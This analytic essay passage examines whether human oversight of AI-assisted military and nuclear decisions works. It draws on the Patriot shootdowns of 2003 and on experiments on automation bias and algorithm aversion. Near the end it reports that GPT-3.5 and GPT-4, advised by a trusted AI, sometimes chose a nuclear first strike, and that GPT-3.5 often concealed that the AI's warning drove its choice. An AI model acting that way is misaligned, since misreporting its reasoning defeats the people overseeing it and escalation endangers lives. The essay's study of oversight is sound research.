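Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a similar criticism of policy. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee such systems. He argues that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can defend a doubtful tool by promising that a person will check its output. On this argument, the rule requiring oversight gives the tool authority before anyone has reviewed its output.

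None of these writers was discussing nuclear weapons. Rubel, Castro and Pham wrote about Facebook, Uber, schoolteachers and criminal sentencing. Green wrote about government algorithms in general, and Elish's nuclear case is a power station. They explain how human involvement could give authority to a machine's conclusion, but they did not measure whether it makes listeners believe the conclusion more.

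### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The laundering view also has a historical case, the use of the American air-defence system Patriot in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army came to rely on automatic mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

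On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Both airmen died. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed crews to fire at such missiles in self-defence.

Philip Coyle, a former director of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft had to be American or British. According to the firebreak view, people will supply this kind of context. But it helps only someone who is asking whose aircraft it is, and the software had identified the object to the crew as a missile.

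Commanders then wanted what Hawley calls a "second look". They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which nominally kept a human in the loop because nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries under him were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

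The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators "to trust the system's software". Most of the time that trust was justified. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, with about one mistaken shootdown for every 20,000.

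The record looks much worse when only engagements are counted. There were so few enemy missiles that two mistakes made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. So an operator could know that the software was almost never wrong about a passing aircraft and still trust it far too much when it reported a missile. Because nuclear attacks are even rarer, nearly every alarm about one would be false.

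An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to call off the engagement after the missile launched. Hawley considered this unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned about relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything. The board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order after warnings about the system had gone unheeded for more than a decade, which closely fits Elish's idea.

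The case is not a perfect fit, because the technology was also blamed. The Defense Science Board criticised Patriot's software, displays and operating philosophy. The Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, and the Army changed its training to teach crews to question the system's output.

The case is good evidence that a machine's error can get past a human check, even one that commanders had added to catch that kind of error. But it is weaker evidence about advice, because Patriot acts on its own in automatic mode, and the tactical director seems to have misunderstood his equipment rather than deferred to a recommendation. The system for identifying friendly aircraft also performed "very poorly", and the board found that a battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its own headquarters.

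Hawley's account of the rules reveals more than the shootdowns do about whether human involvement adds authority. For about 20 years, American policy had required "positive human control" over such weapons without clearly defining it. In his experience, officials confidently said that a system met the requirement even if that meant little more than "a warm body" at the controls. The operator's presence made the system acceptable whether or not the operator could catch a mistake, which is very close to Green's complaint.

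Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, applies the case to nuclear decisions. She writes that Patriots downed "several" friendly aircraft even though human operators were in the loop, while the Defense Science Board counted two such incidents. She worries most that people may lack the time or information to challenge a machine. Reports of hurried target approvals in Gaza have strengthened this fear. She still accepts some use of AI in early warning because it might give leaders more time to decide.

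### From missile defence to nuclear decisions

Saltini and Pan argue that a pledge to keep people in the loop creates "a false sense of security", because a government can follow this rule and believe it has met its duty to reduce nuclear risk, although nobody has shown that the rule keeps the risk low. This is Green's criticism applied to agreements between states. It also widens the claim about authority, because the human presence now reassures foreign governments and the public too.

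The journalist Joshua Keating has helped bring this worry to general readers. In *When it comes to nukes and AI, people are worried about the wrong thing*, Keating (2025) argues that we should fear a person who consults an AI about whether to launch, rather than an AI that launches by itself. He quotes Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, who says AI may make it "more likely that humans will kill you with a nuclear weapon". In the podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating*, Anderson, Keating and Patja (2026) discuss what a human in the loop is worth if "the human is getting all their information from AI".

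In the podcast, Keating also counts Zbigniew Brzezinski among the people who sensed that a computer warning was wrong. But in Robert Gates's account, Brzezinski believed the warning. If it is accurate, that account better supports the view that people give machine conclusions authority by passing them on, because Brzezinski heard the computer's false output by telephone from his own assistant, William Odom, who also gave him the correction. We can't know whether hearing it from Odom made any difference, since Brzezinski might have believed a screen just as readily.

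Singer's position is more moderate than his remark suggests. In AI Frontiers he argues that political leaders would not "blindly follow" an AI's advice against their own judgment. He emphasises the dangers of arms races, miscalculation and weapons that leave less time to respond. He also worries about AI that invents information and about overconfident people who misunderstand what it can do.

He is probably right about that, but the laundering view could be correct even if no president defers to a chatbot. Leaders can overrule advice that conflicts with their own judgment only if they formed that judgment separately. If their staff used AI to choose the reports, write the summary and rank the options, AI has already influenced their judgment, and they may see no conflict.

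Generative AI, which produces new text and images, could strengthen that influence by supplying whole scenarios. Officers can check one sensor's reading against another's, but they have no similar check for a story about what an adversary will do next month. Some scholars of nuclear strategy fear that staff who repeatedly see vivid scenarios of an unlikely escalation will begin to plan for it as if it were likely. They also fear that such scenarios will lead staff to see ambiguous military movements as clearly hostile. If a government then raises its alert level, the adversary may do the same, and each side's software will have new data that support its forecast.

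The scenarios may lean towards war. Nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so models have to learn from theory, books and exercises. Keating mentions recent studies in which language models playing war games recommended nuclear signalling or use sooner than human players did. But the feared spiral comes from theory and imagined crises, and no one has observed it in a real one. Staff could also ask the same software for peaceful explanations of an adversary's behaviour, which might widen their thinking.

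### Human staff frame and filter too

One objection is that leaders have always depended on other people to select what they see. Aides decide which reports a president reads, and generals decide which options to present. Human staff have also framed matters disastrously. In the 1950s, American officials believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Neither gap existed, but according to AI Frontiers, both beliefs contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. If framing by people is an ordinary part of government, it is unclear why framing by software would be especially dangerous.

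Keating (2026) wrote *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* after CNN reported that AI-assisted intelligence had misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. The article quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution. She acknowledges that bad intelligence officers existed long before AI and that they never questioned where their data came from. But with AI, she says, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see where the data came from.

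If an aide leaves out a report, the president can ask why and get an answer, but even a language model's designers can't always explain its output. Rival staffs also tend to leave out different things, while offices that share the same software may all miss the same report.

The objection is still partly right. The software's framing should be compared with the human framing it replaces, and the fact that AI frames information is not by itself evidence against it. Aboard the *Vincennes*, the computer tracked the airliner's course correctly, but the crew misread it because of their expectations. A government that removed software from its briefings might get worse briefings.

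This objection is weaker against the claim about authority. A president who knows that a general always favours striking first can discount the general's advice. But if the general presents an AI assessment as their own opinion, the president can't also correct for the software's bias, because nobody has mentioned the software.

### Agreeing with good advice

Another objection is that a leader who agrees with good advice from a machine is not concealing anything, just as people who accept sound advice from doctors or engineers are not. If the software correctly indicates that there is no attack, and the president accepts this and stands the forces down, it would be odd to complain that the machine had too much influence.

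This is right, and it rules out any use of the word that treats all agreement with a machine as suspect. But the argument depends on the arrangement's result, which nobody knows when the president has to decide. A reviewer who approves everything will approve all the good advice, and will look excellent until the first serious error. The test of a reviewer is whether they would have noticed wrong advice, and a run of correct decisions can't show that unless the machine was wrong in some of those cases.

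Even good advice can hide how much of it came from a machine. Rubel and colleagues imagine a court that thinks carefully about a sentence but writes only that it agrees with the software's report. The court has met its duty to deliberate, and the sentence may be fair, but the court has failed to explain its decision because nobody can tell how much the judges contributed. Similarly, an adviser who tells the president "the software reported a launch, I telephoned the radar station, and its crew can see the missiles too" has not laundered the software's conclusion, even if the software did most of the analysis. An adviser who says only "I agree that this is an attack" may have checked just as carefully, but the president cannot know that.

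## Do military and security professionals accept wrong machine advice?

Experimenters can deliberately give people wrong machine advice and count how many follow it, which nobody would dare to do in a warning centre. Researchers have done this with future officers at West Point and the Australian Defence Force Academy. Other teams have studied whether soldiers prefer human intelligence to a machine's, how far senior officers say they trust AI, and how security staff behave when a crisis involves AI. Most of these studies found more resistance to machines than the laundering view would suggest, but one found the opposite, and resistance has drawbacks as well as benefits.

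### An aircraft test for civilians and cadets

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, which provides a civilian baseline for comparison with professionals. People decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, received advice, and could then change their answers. Those with a little familiarity with AI tended to trust it too much, while those with greater knowledge tended to show better judgment. This is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

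Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets learned to check the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and part of the picture obscured. They then usually received a recommendation. The researchers attributed it to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described the source as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still going through it, and decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

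For comparison, the researchers used the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. They scored only responses to AI advice on the five easier aircraft, where a careful person could check the advice against the guide.

| | Cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice on an easier aircraft | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all those trials | 3.9% (20) | 9.0% (143) |
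| Predicted rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all those trials | 44.4% (229) | 45.1% (718) |

The two rates for wrong advice have different denominators. The 3.9 per cent is a share of all 516 trials, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The 8.3 per cent comes from a statistical model of the trials in which the AI was wrong, so it is much more relevant to a warning centre. The two figures agree. If the advice was wrong in about half of the trials, the 20 mistakes are about 8 per cent of those trials. The sample is small, though, and the model's 95 per cent confidence interval for the cadets runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent.

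The 8 per cent figure may understate how readily cadets accepted wrong advice. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only a cadet whose first answer was right. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right. If they did about as well on the easier trials, wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer about 200 times, and they switched to the wrong answer in 20 of those cases, or one in ten. The same rough calculation suggests that the young civilians, who got 52 per cent right in practice, switched about a third of the time. But the civilians were doing hardly better than chance, and it is sensible to take advice when guessing.

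### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think military education may be the reason. West Point teaches every cadet about AI, and the cadets scored much higher than the civilians on AI knowledge and experience. They were also more sceptical. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians clearly agreed.

This explanation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. In the model, none of a person's background in AI, trust in AI or practice score predicted whether they followed wrong advice. The practice result means that greater skill at recognising aircraft does not obviously explain the gap, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The gap could also reflect other differences between the two groups. The cadets were at an American academy in 2025, while the civilians came from nine countries and answered three years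 earlier. About 72 per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians. The cadets also volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey.

Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap does little harm, because recognising an aircraft from its wings and tail does not depend on knowing about technology. This argument is reasonable for the first answer but less convincing for the decision to accept an AI's correction, since the public has had a good deal of experience with AI and its mistakes since 2022.

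The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst as for an AI, but nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as well tested rather than untested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. The cadets' instinct was reasonable, since a well-tested system usually deserves more trust outside the experiment. But the researchers made the well-tested source wrong as often as the untested one, so the description was no guide to accuracy, and the cadets had no way to check it. Operators of a new missile-warning classifier would be in much the same position, because they would have no real attacks to judge it by.

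The experiment also tested only commission errors. When no advice came, the researchers told participants that their team could not reach them and moved on to the next aircraft. So the results don't cover omission errors, such as an officer who stops watching the sensors because the software has given no warning.

### How much good advice did they reject?

Both cadets and civilians seem to have rejected correct advice in almost half of all trials, which is alarming if the figures are taken at face value. Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

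The counts make that hard to believe. If the AI was right in about half of the 516 trials, it gave the cadets correct advice roughly 260 times. To have rejected a correction 229 times, they would have had to misidentify almost 90 per cent of those aircraft at first, after getting 77 per cent right in practice. It is much more likely that in many of the 229 trials the cadet was right from the start, the AI agreed, and the cadet left the answer alone.

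Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the cadets seldom accepted wrong advice they could check, but poor evidence of how often they rejected advice that would have corrected them.

### Trainees who ignored the labels

Australian trainee officers seem to have ignored the machine altogether. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 of them in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner who used a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They were allowed to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. They watched 12 clips, each about 20 seconds long, of a stranger carrying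 either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or a phone. In some clips the researchers had added boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

Wrong labels did not significantly increase the number of bad decisions the trainees made, and correct labels did not significantly reduce it. The trainees appear to have relied on what they saw themselves. Dobos and colleagues point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume that soldiers will pay attention to it.

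The participants had good reason to doubt the labels, since the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong and they could see the stranger on the screen. But an officer in a warning centre can't look at the missile field, and knows about it only through sensors and software. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

By ignoring the labels, the trainees may also have missed a chance to make fewer mistakes. In one of the two sets of clips, they were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, so they fired at people who posed no threat. Supporters of the firebreak view can point out that wrong labels did not mislead the trainees. But correct labels made no detectable difference either, even though there were plenty of mistakes they could have prevented.

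### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, has the largest military sample. Researchers built a close replica of an AI system that helps select targets and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would do heavy collateral damage.

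*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026) describes research by the law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software, and the team found no sign of automation bias. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

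This finding seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers defer to machines by reflex, but it concerns the source of the advice, not whether the advice was wrong. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes the question as whether decision-makers would defer more to AI or rely more on human assessments. Suppose that soldiers approve 70 of every 100 strikes that analysts recommend and only 60 of every 100 that software recommends. They are averse to the software, but if ten of its 100 recommendations were mistaken, all ten could still be among the 60 approved. Reluctance to approve machine recommendations reduces the number of errors that get through only if it leads soldiers to reject at least some of the wrong ones.

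The same problem affects the most practical result. When the researchers gave participants more information about the basis for a recommendation, aversion fell and, according to the abstract, people evaluated recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky goes further and writes that the extra detail "eliminated the gap" between human and machine sources. That would be good news if people used the detail to accept sound recommendations and reject unsound ones, but not if it simply made every recommendation more persuasive. Approval rates for human and machine sources don't show which happened in Israel. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or overly demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI.

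### Sceptical soldiers in a trusting organisation

Reports from the war in Gaza seem to contradict the Israeli experiments. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises a +972 Magazine investigation, which reported that the Israeli military used AI to select more than 30,000 targets with minimal human input. The investigation also reported that personnel early in the war ignored the fact that one in ten of the AI's identifications was false.

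Relying on a later investigation by the *Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. They interpret the use of the system as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. That makes the individual operators look less careless, but it moves the problem up to their commanders. If commanders accept a certain error rate, wrong recommendations will get through even if every operator dislikes the software.

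Experiments on individuals leave out the pressure an organisation can put on its staff to trust a machine. A participant has no commander waiting for an answer and no standing order to treat the software as good enough. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and that the harm would then come from the organisation rather than from an operator's bias. The Patriot crews of 2003 are a real example, since the Army had trained them to trust the system's software.

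The number of recommendations also affects how much a sceptic can do. As an illustration, Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces fifty in a day. He worries that armies will then destroy far more, even within the law. At those rates, people would also have about 180 times as many recommendations to review, so a doubtful officer would have to approve some without proper scrutiny.

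### What senior officers say they trust

The people who advise presidents in a crisis are much older than cadets. The closest group to them in this research is the sample in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026). In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American armed forces will draw future generals and admirals from among them.

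Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, a survey that randomly varies several features of invented cases to estimate how much each feature matters. The officers imagined the US Army using a new AI technology in a large war against an equally strong opponent. They rated nine versions of the technology from strong distrust to strong trust, and he converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

The officers' trust rose with precision, from 0.59 for a moderately precise system to 0.70 for the most precise. Trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control between human and machine, and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. The officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes. Civilian deaths affected trust most, and it fell to 0.47 when the technology led to the highest number of deaths. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added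 that AI was a big part of the future.

These thoughtful answers count against the idea that senior officers are naive about AI. But the survey measured attitudes, and the laundering view is about behaviour. Nobody in the survey received advice from an AI and had to act on it. An officer may believe that AI needs close supervision and still accept its output when he is tired and has only minutes to decide. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. His scenario also described a technology used on ground, air or space platforms during a war, not a system advising leaders on whether to fight. He argues that officers' attitudes carry over from the first use to the second, but suggests that sceptics test this with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war.

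One of his results should worry supporters of the firebreak view: the promise of supervision reassured these officers almost as much as a large improvement in accuracy. Replacing full autonomy with shared control raised trust by 0.09, as did adding international regulation, while going from moderate to maximum precision raised it by 0.11. The added trust in supervised systems is justified if supervisors catch mistakes, but the survey gave the officers no information about whether they would. Ben Green's complaint about oversight rules for government algorithms applies here too.

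### AI as the enemy's weapon and as an adviser

Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University has put security professionals through several simulated crises. In some of these crises, the AI belongs to the other side, so his results are easy to misuse.

In Whyte's *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem* (2025), almost 700 professionals in emergency management and homeland security had to respond to a foreign government's interference in an election, according to a summary by his department, the VCU Wilder School. The summary says they came from the United States and three European countries, but Whyte's abstract mentions only the United States. Some faced human hackers, some faced hackers with AI tools, and some learned that an AI program was directing the whole attack. Those in the last group hesitated, doubted their training and asked for more intelligence.

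A small number of participants did the opposite. They believed AI could eventually replace their profession, and they took rash risks against the AI-directed attack, contrary to their training. Education and experience normally led people towards prudent choices, but had much less effect on this group.

These findings don't show whether people accept advice from their own side's machines, and they should not count as evidence of algorithm aversion. Most participants became more cautious, but the average response may not predict what happens in a warning centre, where only a few officers are on duty at a time and one of them might belong to the rash minority. Petrov thought that a different officer in his place would have reported an attack.

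In another study, *Bolts from the blue*, Whyte looked at AI used by the participants' own side. The VCU Wilder School describes two large simulations with military and policy professionals, who had either no AI, AI as decision support, or AI with the authority to make decisions. When the AI had authority, people hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence. When it only supported their decisions, they behaved much as people normally do in a crisis.

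Professionals were uneasy about a machine in charge, but the unease largely disappeared once the machine was only helping. This matters for official policy because decision support is the role governments want AI to have. Officers who behave normally aren't necessarily deferring to the machine, since ordinary crisis behaviour includes asking hard questions. But if officers aren't wary of AI that only advises, a government can't count on their general wariness of AI to protect it from bad advice.

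*Learning to trust Skynet* (Whyte, 2023) reports the clearest result against the firebreak view, from an earlier pair of experiments on cyber conflict. Technical expertise helped people judge whether an AI's input was useful and credible, which fits the idea that training can overcome bias. But when people thought a human was also in the loop, expertise helped less, and they became willing to act on less information. Whyte calls this worrying because effective human oversight is hard to build.

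This finding is troubling for nuclear command because many people handle a missile warning. An analyst may check the software less carefully because a senior officer will look at it next, and the senior officer may ask for less information because an analyst has already looked. Each acts reasonably but weakens the other's check. Whyte's experiments concerned cyber operations, and acting on less information is not the same as accepting a falsehood, but his result suggests that the presence of other reviewers can make a professional less careful. The tests at West Point and in Australia could not have detected this effect because each participant worked alone.

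### From trainees to commanders

Trained personnel do not approve whatever a machine tells them, so we can reject the crudest version of the laundering view. Future officers usually did not follow a machine's wrong advice when they could check it themselves. The Israeli research suggests that serving personnel are also warier of software than of human colleagues, at least when judging strikes that could kill many civilians.

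An error rate of 8 per cent, though low for a classroom exercise, would be high for a missile warning. Conditions at West Point were also easier than those of real command.

The cadets could see the evidence. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder aircraft, in which one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, because nobody could tell from the picture whether the advice was right. That was a sensible way to measure bias, since following advice you can't check isn't necessarily a mistake. But a president or senior commander usually can't check the advice either, because they receive a conclusion and perhaps a summary of the reasons for it, and have no guide to compare it with.

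The AI advising the cadets was also wrong about half the time, which no operator would tolerate for long. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A cadet who saw ten aircraft in twelve minutes had no chance to become complacent, the way operators of a reliable classifier might.

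Seniority could make officers either more or less likely to accept wrong machine advice. Experienced officers have more knowledge with which to contradict the machine and more standing to do so, but they are also further from the sensors and depend more on reports from subordinates. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other branches of the armed forces, and mid- and late-career officers. So far, the direct tests of wrong advice have used students in their late teens and twenties, while the evidence on senior officers consists of what they say about their own trust.

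### When aversion lets an error through

Greater distrust of AI among soldiers makes everyone safer only if the machine's mistakes are all false warnings. A machine can also correctly identify an attack warning as false, and an officer who distrusts the machine may pass the warning on anyway.

Suppose that satellites report five missile launches during a crisis, and the duty officer estimates a 60 per cent chance that the attack is real. A classifier compares the flashes with known reflections of sunlight and correctly estimates 5 per cent. If the officer gives the classifier's estimate a weight of one tenth, the combined estimate is still 54.5 per cent, and the officer passes the warning up the chain of command. With a weight of seven tenths, it would be 21.5 per cent. In the opposite case, the officer correctly suspects a false alarm and estimates 10 per cent, while the classifier wrongly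 estimates 90. A weight of one tenth then gives 18 per cent, and a weight of seven tenths gives 66. Distrusting the classifier protects the officer from its error in the second case but leads the officer to pass on a false alarm in the first, so only an officer whose trust is calibrated to the classifier's reliability can do well in both.

This matters in practice because some of the most attractive uses of AI in early warning are meant to reassure operators. Northrop Grumman's planned software for reducing false missile tracks would be useful mainly for identifying tracks that were not missiles. If operators ignored it as completely as the Australian trainees ignored their labels, it would prevent no false alarms. They would also be most inclined to overrule it in a crisis, when they already expected an attack, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

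The Israeli results don't show whether a nuclear officer would distrust an AI's warning of an attack more than its report of a false alarm. Aversion was strongest when a strike would do heavy collateral damage. People may be reluctant to kill on a machine's advice, in which case they would doubt an AI that reported an attack but accept one that reported a false alarm. Or they may distrust machines whenever the stakes are high, in which case they would discount both reports equally. The results fit either explanation because participants were deciding whether to approve strikes, and refusing was always the more peaceful choice. The cautious choice is less clear in a warning centre, where an officer who fears a surprise attack may think it safer to ignore the machine and raise the alarm.

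## Do the findings carry over to nuclear decisions?

The experiments with cadets and soldiers dealt with aircraft and conventional strikes. An experiment in an undergraduate thesis, which Tao summarises in *AI-nuclear integration*, comes closer to a nuclear decision. Participants saw an AI's warning of a nuclear attack alongside indicators that suggested no attack was coming. Tao modelled the situation on the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983.

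### A simulated first strike

Each of 113 participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they read 25 warning indicators. Some were reassuring, such as "no abnormalities", and others were alarming, such as a sudden near-silence in communications, which might mean North Korea had switched to secure channels before an attack. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to launch a nuclear strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

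One group had no AI. The other two also read a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, although Tao had manipulated its output. For one of these groups, the AI's assessment roughly matched the outcome in all four early crises. For the other, it failed once by giving an absurdly high risk when the indicators were calm.

In the fifth crisis the indicators again looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended striking first. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the three published rates and the total of 113.

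| Group | People | Launched a first strike | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| AI that had always been right | 35 | 11 | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 44 | 4 | 9.1% |

The trusted AI raised the launch rate from 8.8 to 31.4 per cent, an increase of 22.6 percentage points. Among 100 people like these, about 91 would have held back from a nuclear strike without the AI, and it would have led about 23 of them, or a quarter, to launch. Most of the group with the trusted AI, 24 people out of 35, still refused to launch. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on about eight extra launches, and a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 41 points.

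The figure combines the influence of the AI's estimate, its recommendation and its record, which the experiment can't separate. The record was weak evidence of the AI's accuracy, because coin flips would get four yes-or-no predictions in a row right one time in 16. Even if the AI's estimate was right, there was a one in three chance that the strike would start a nuclear war with a country that was not about to attack.

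The AI changed what people believed as well as what they did. Participants with the trusted AI gave higher estimates of the danger, and across the five crises those estimates predicted launches well. Participants tended to launch once their estimate passed about 61 per cent, just below the AI's figure of 67. Someone whose own reading of the indicators suggested a 20 per cent chance of attack would have had to give the AI's figure a weight of almost nine tenths to reach 61 per cent. So those who launched had probably either adopted the AI's estimate almost entirely or followed its recommendation. If the AI had given 95 per cent, a weight of just over half would have been enough.

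The group that had seen the AI fail launched about as rarely as the group with no AI. Tao describes this as inoculation against automation bias, and it is the most encouraging result in the thesis. However, the earlier failure was a false alarm on calm indicators, the same kind of mistake the AI made in the fifth crisis. The experiment did not test whether these participants would have recognised a different kind of mistake or believed a correct warning of an attack, so they may have learned when to trust the AI or may just have started ignoring it.

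Tao also gave the survey to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither launched in the fifth crisis. With the trusted AI's advice, GPT-3.5 launched nine times and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the AI's warning and wrote that the indicators themselves looked dangerous. Both models are several generations old and ten runs per condition is a very small sample, but the result casts doubt on any plan to have one AI system review another's warnings.

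### Would a human adviser have had the same effect?

The participants were not much like the people who would handle a real warning. Their average age was 27, and 68 per cent reported no significant relevant expertise. Only 7 per cent knew much about nuclear security, and 9 per cent had a link to the armed forces. They also had to decide whether to strike first because of a forecast, whereas Petrov had to decide what to report about missiles that seemed to be already in flight. The study tested only one crisis, so the result may depend on the details of that crisis.

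A more basic problem is that no group received the same advice from a person. Tao acknowledges that a credible human analyst who gave a 67 per cent chance of attack might have persuaded just as many people. If so, the 22.6 points would measure deference to any adviser with a good record, not a particular tendency to defer to AI.

A study of American military cadets makes that explanation more plausible. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with either a robot assistant or a human one. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. After the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot (49 per cent) and 10 of the 21 with a human (48 per cent) changed their answers. The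 assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answers changed them again.

The groups were too small to rule out a fairly large difference between robot and human advisers. The question also had no correct answer, so a cadet who changed sides wasn't making a mistake. But the West Point cadets, whose questions did have correct answers, also changed their minds about as often for a human analyst as for an AI. If the same is true in a nuclear crisis, replacing the AI with an equally confident analyst would not make leaders more careful.

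### Advice that people cannot check

Tao's participants could compare the AI's conclusion with the indicators. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave participants little opportunity to make such a comparison. They asked 135 students, and later 423 American adults online, to play drone operators who had to kill enemies and spare civilians. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them images of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

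In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial pictures for about two thirds of a second each. Every picture had a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned that it could make mistakes, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random, without analysing the pictures.

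When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answers 58 per cent of the time and the online participants 67 per cent. In those rounds, the students' accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent, and the online group's fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Random advice could lower accuracy that much because people's first answers were usually right, so the robot was mostly disagreeing with correct answers.

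People had some reason to defer to the robot. On average they were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, nobody told them how well they or the robot were doing, and the online group thought the robot was better at the task than they were. The experiment mainly shows how much people trust a machine by default when they don't know how good it is. They also became about 16 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An officer who wrongly suspected an attack could likewise become more confident if an AI agreed.

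These reversal rates are far higher than the rate at which West Point cadets followed wrong advice about aircraft they could inspect. One likely reason is that the cadets could still see the evidence, but the groups and tasks differed in many other ways. Holbrook and colleagues tested no military sample and write that their task bears no resemblance to real procedures for detecting threats.

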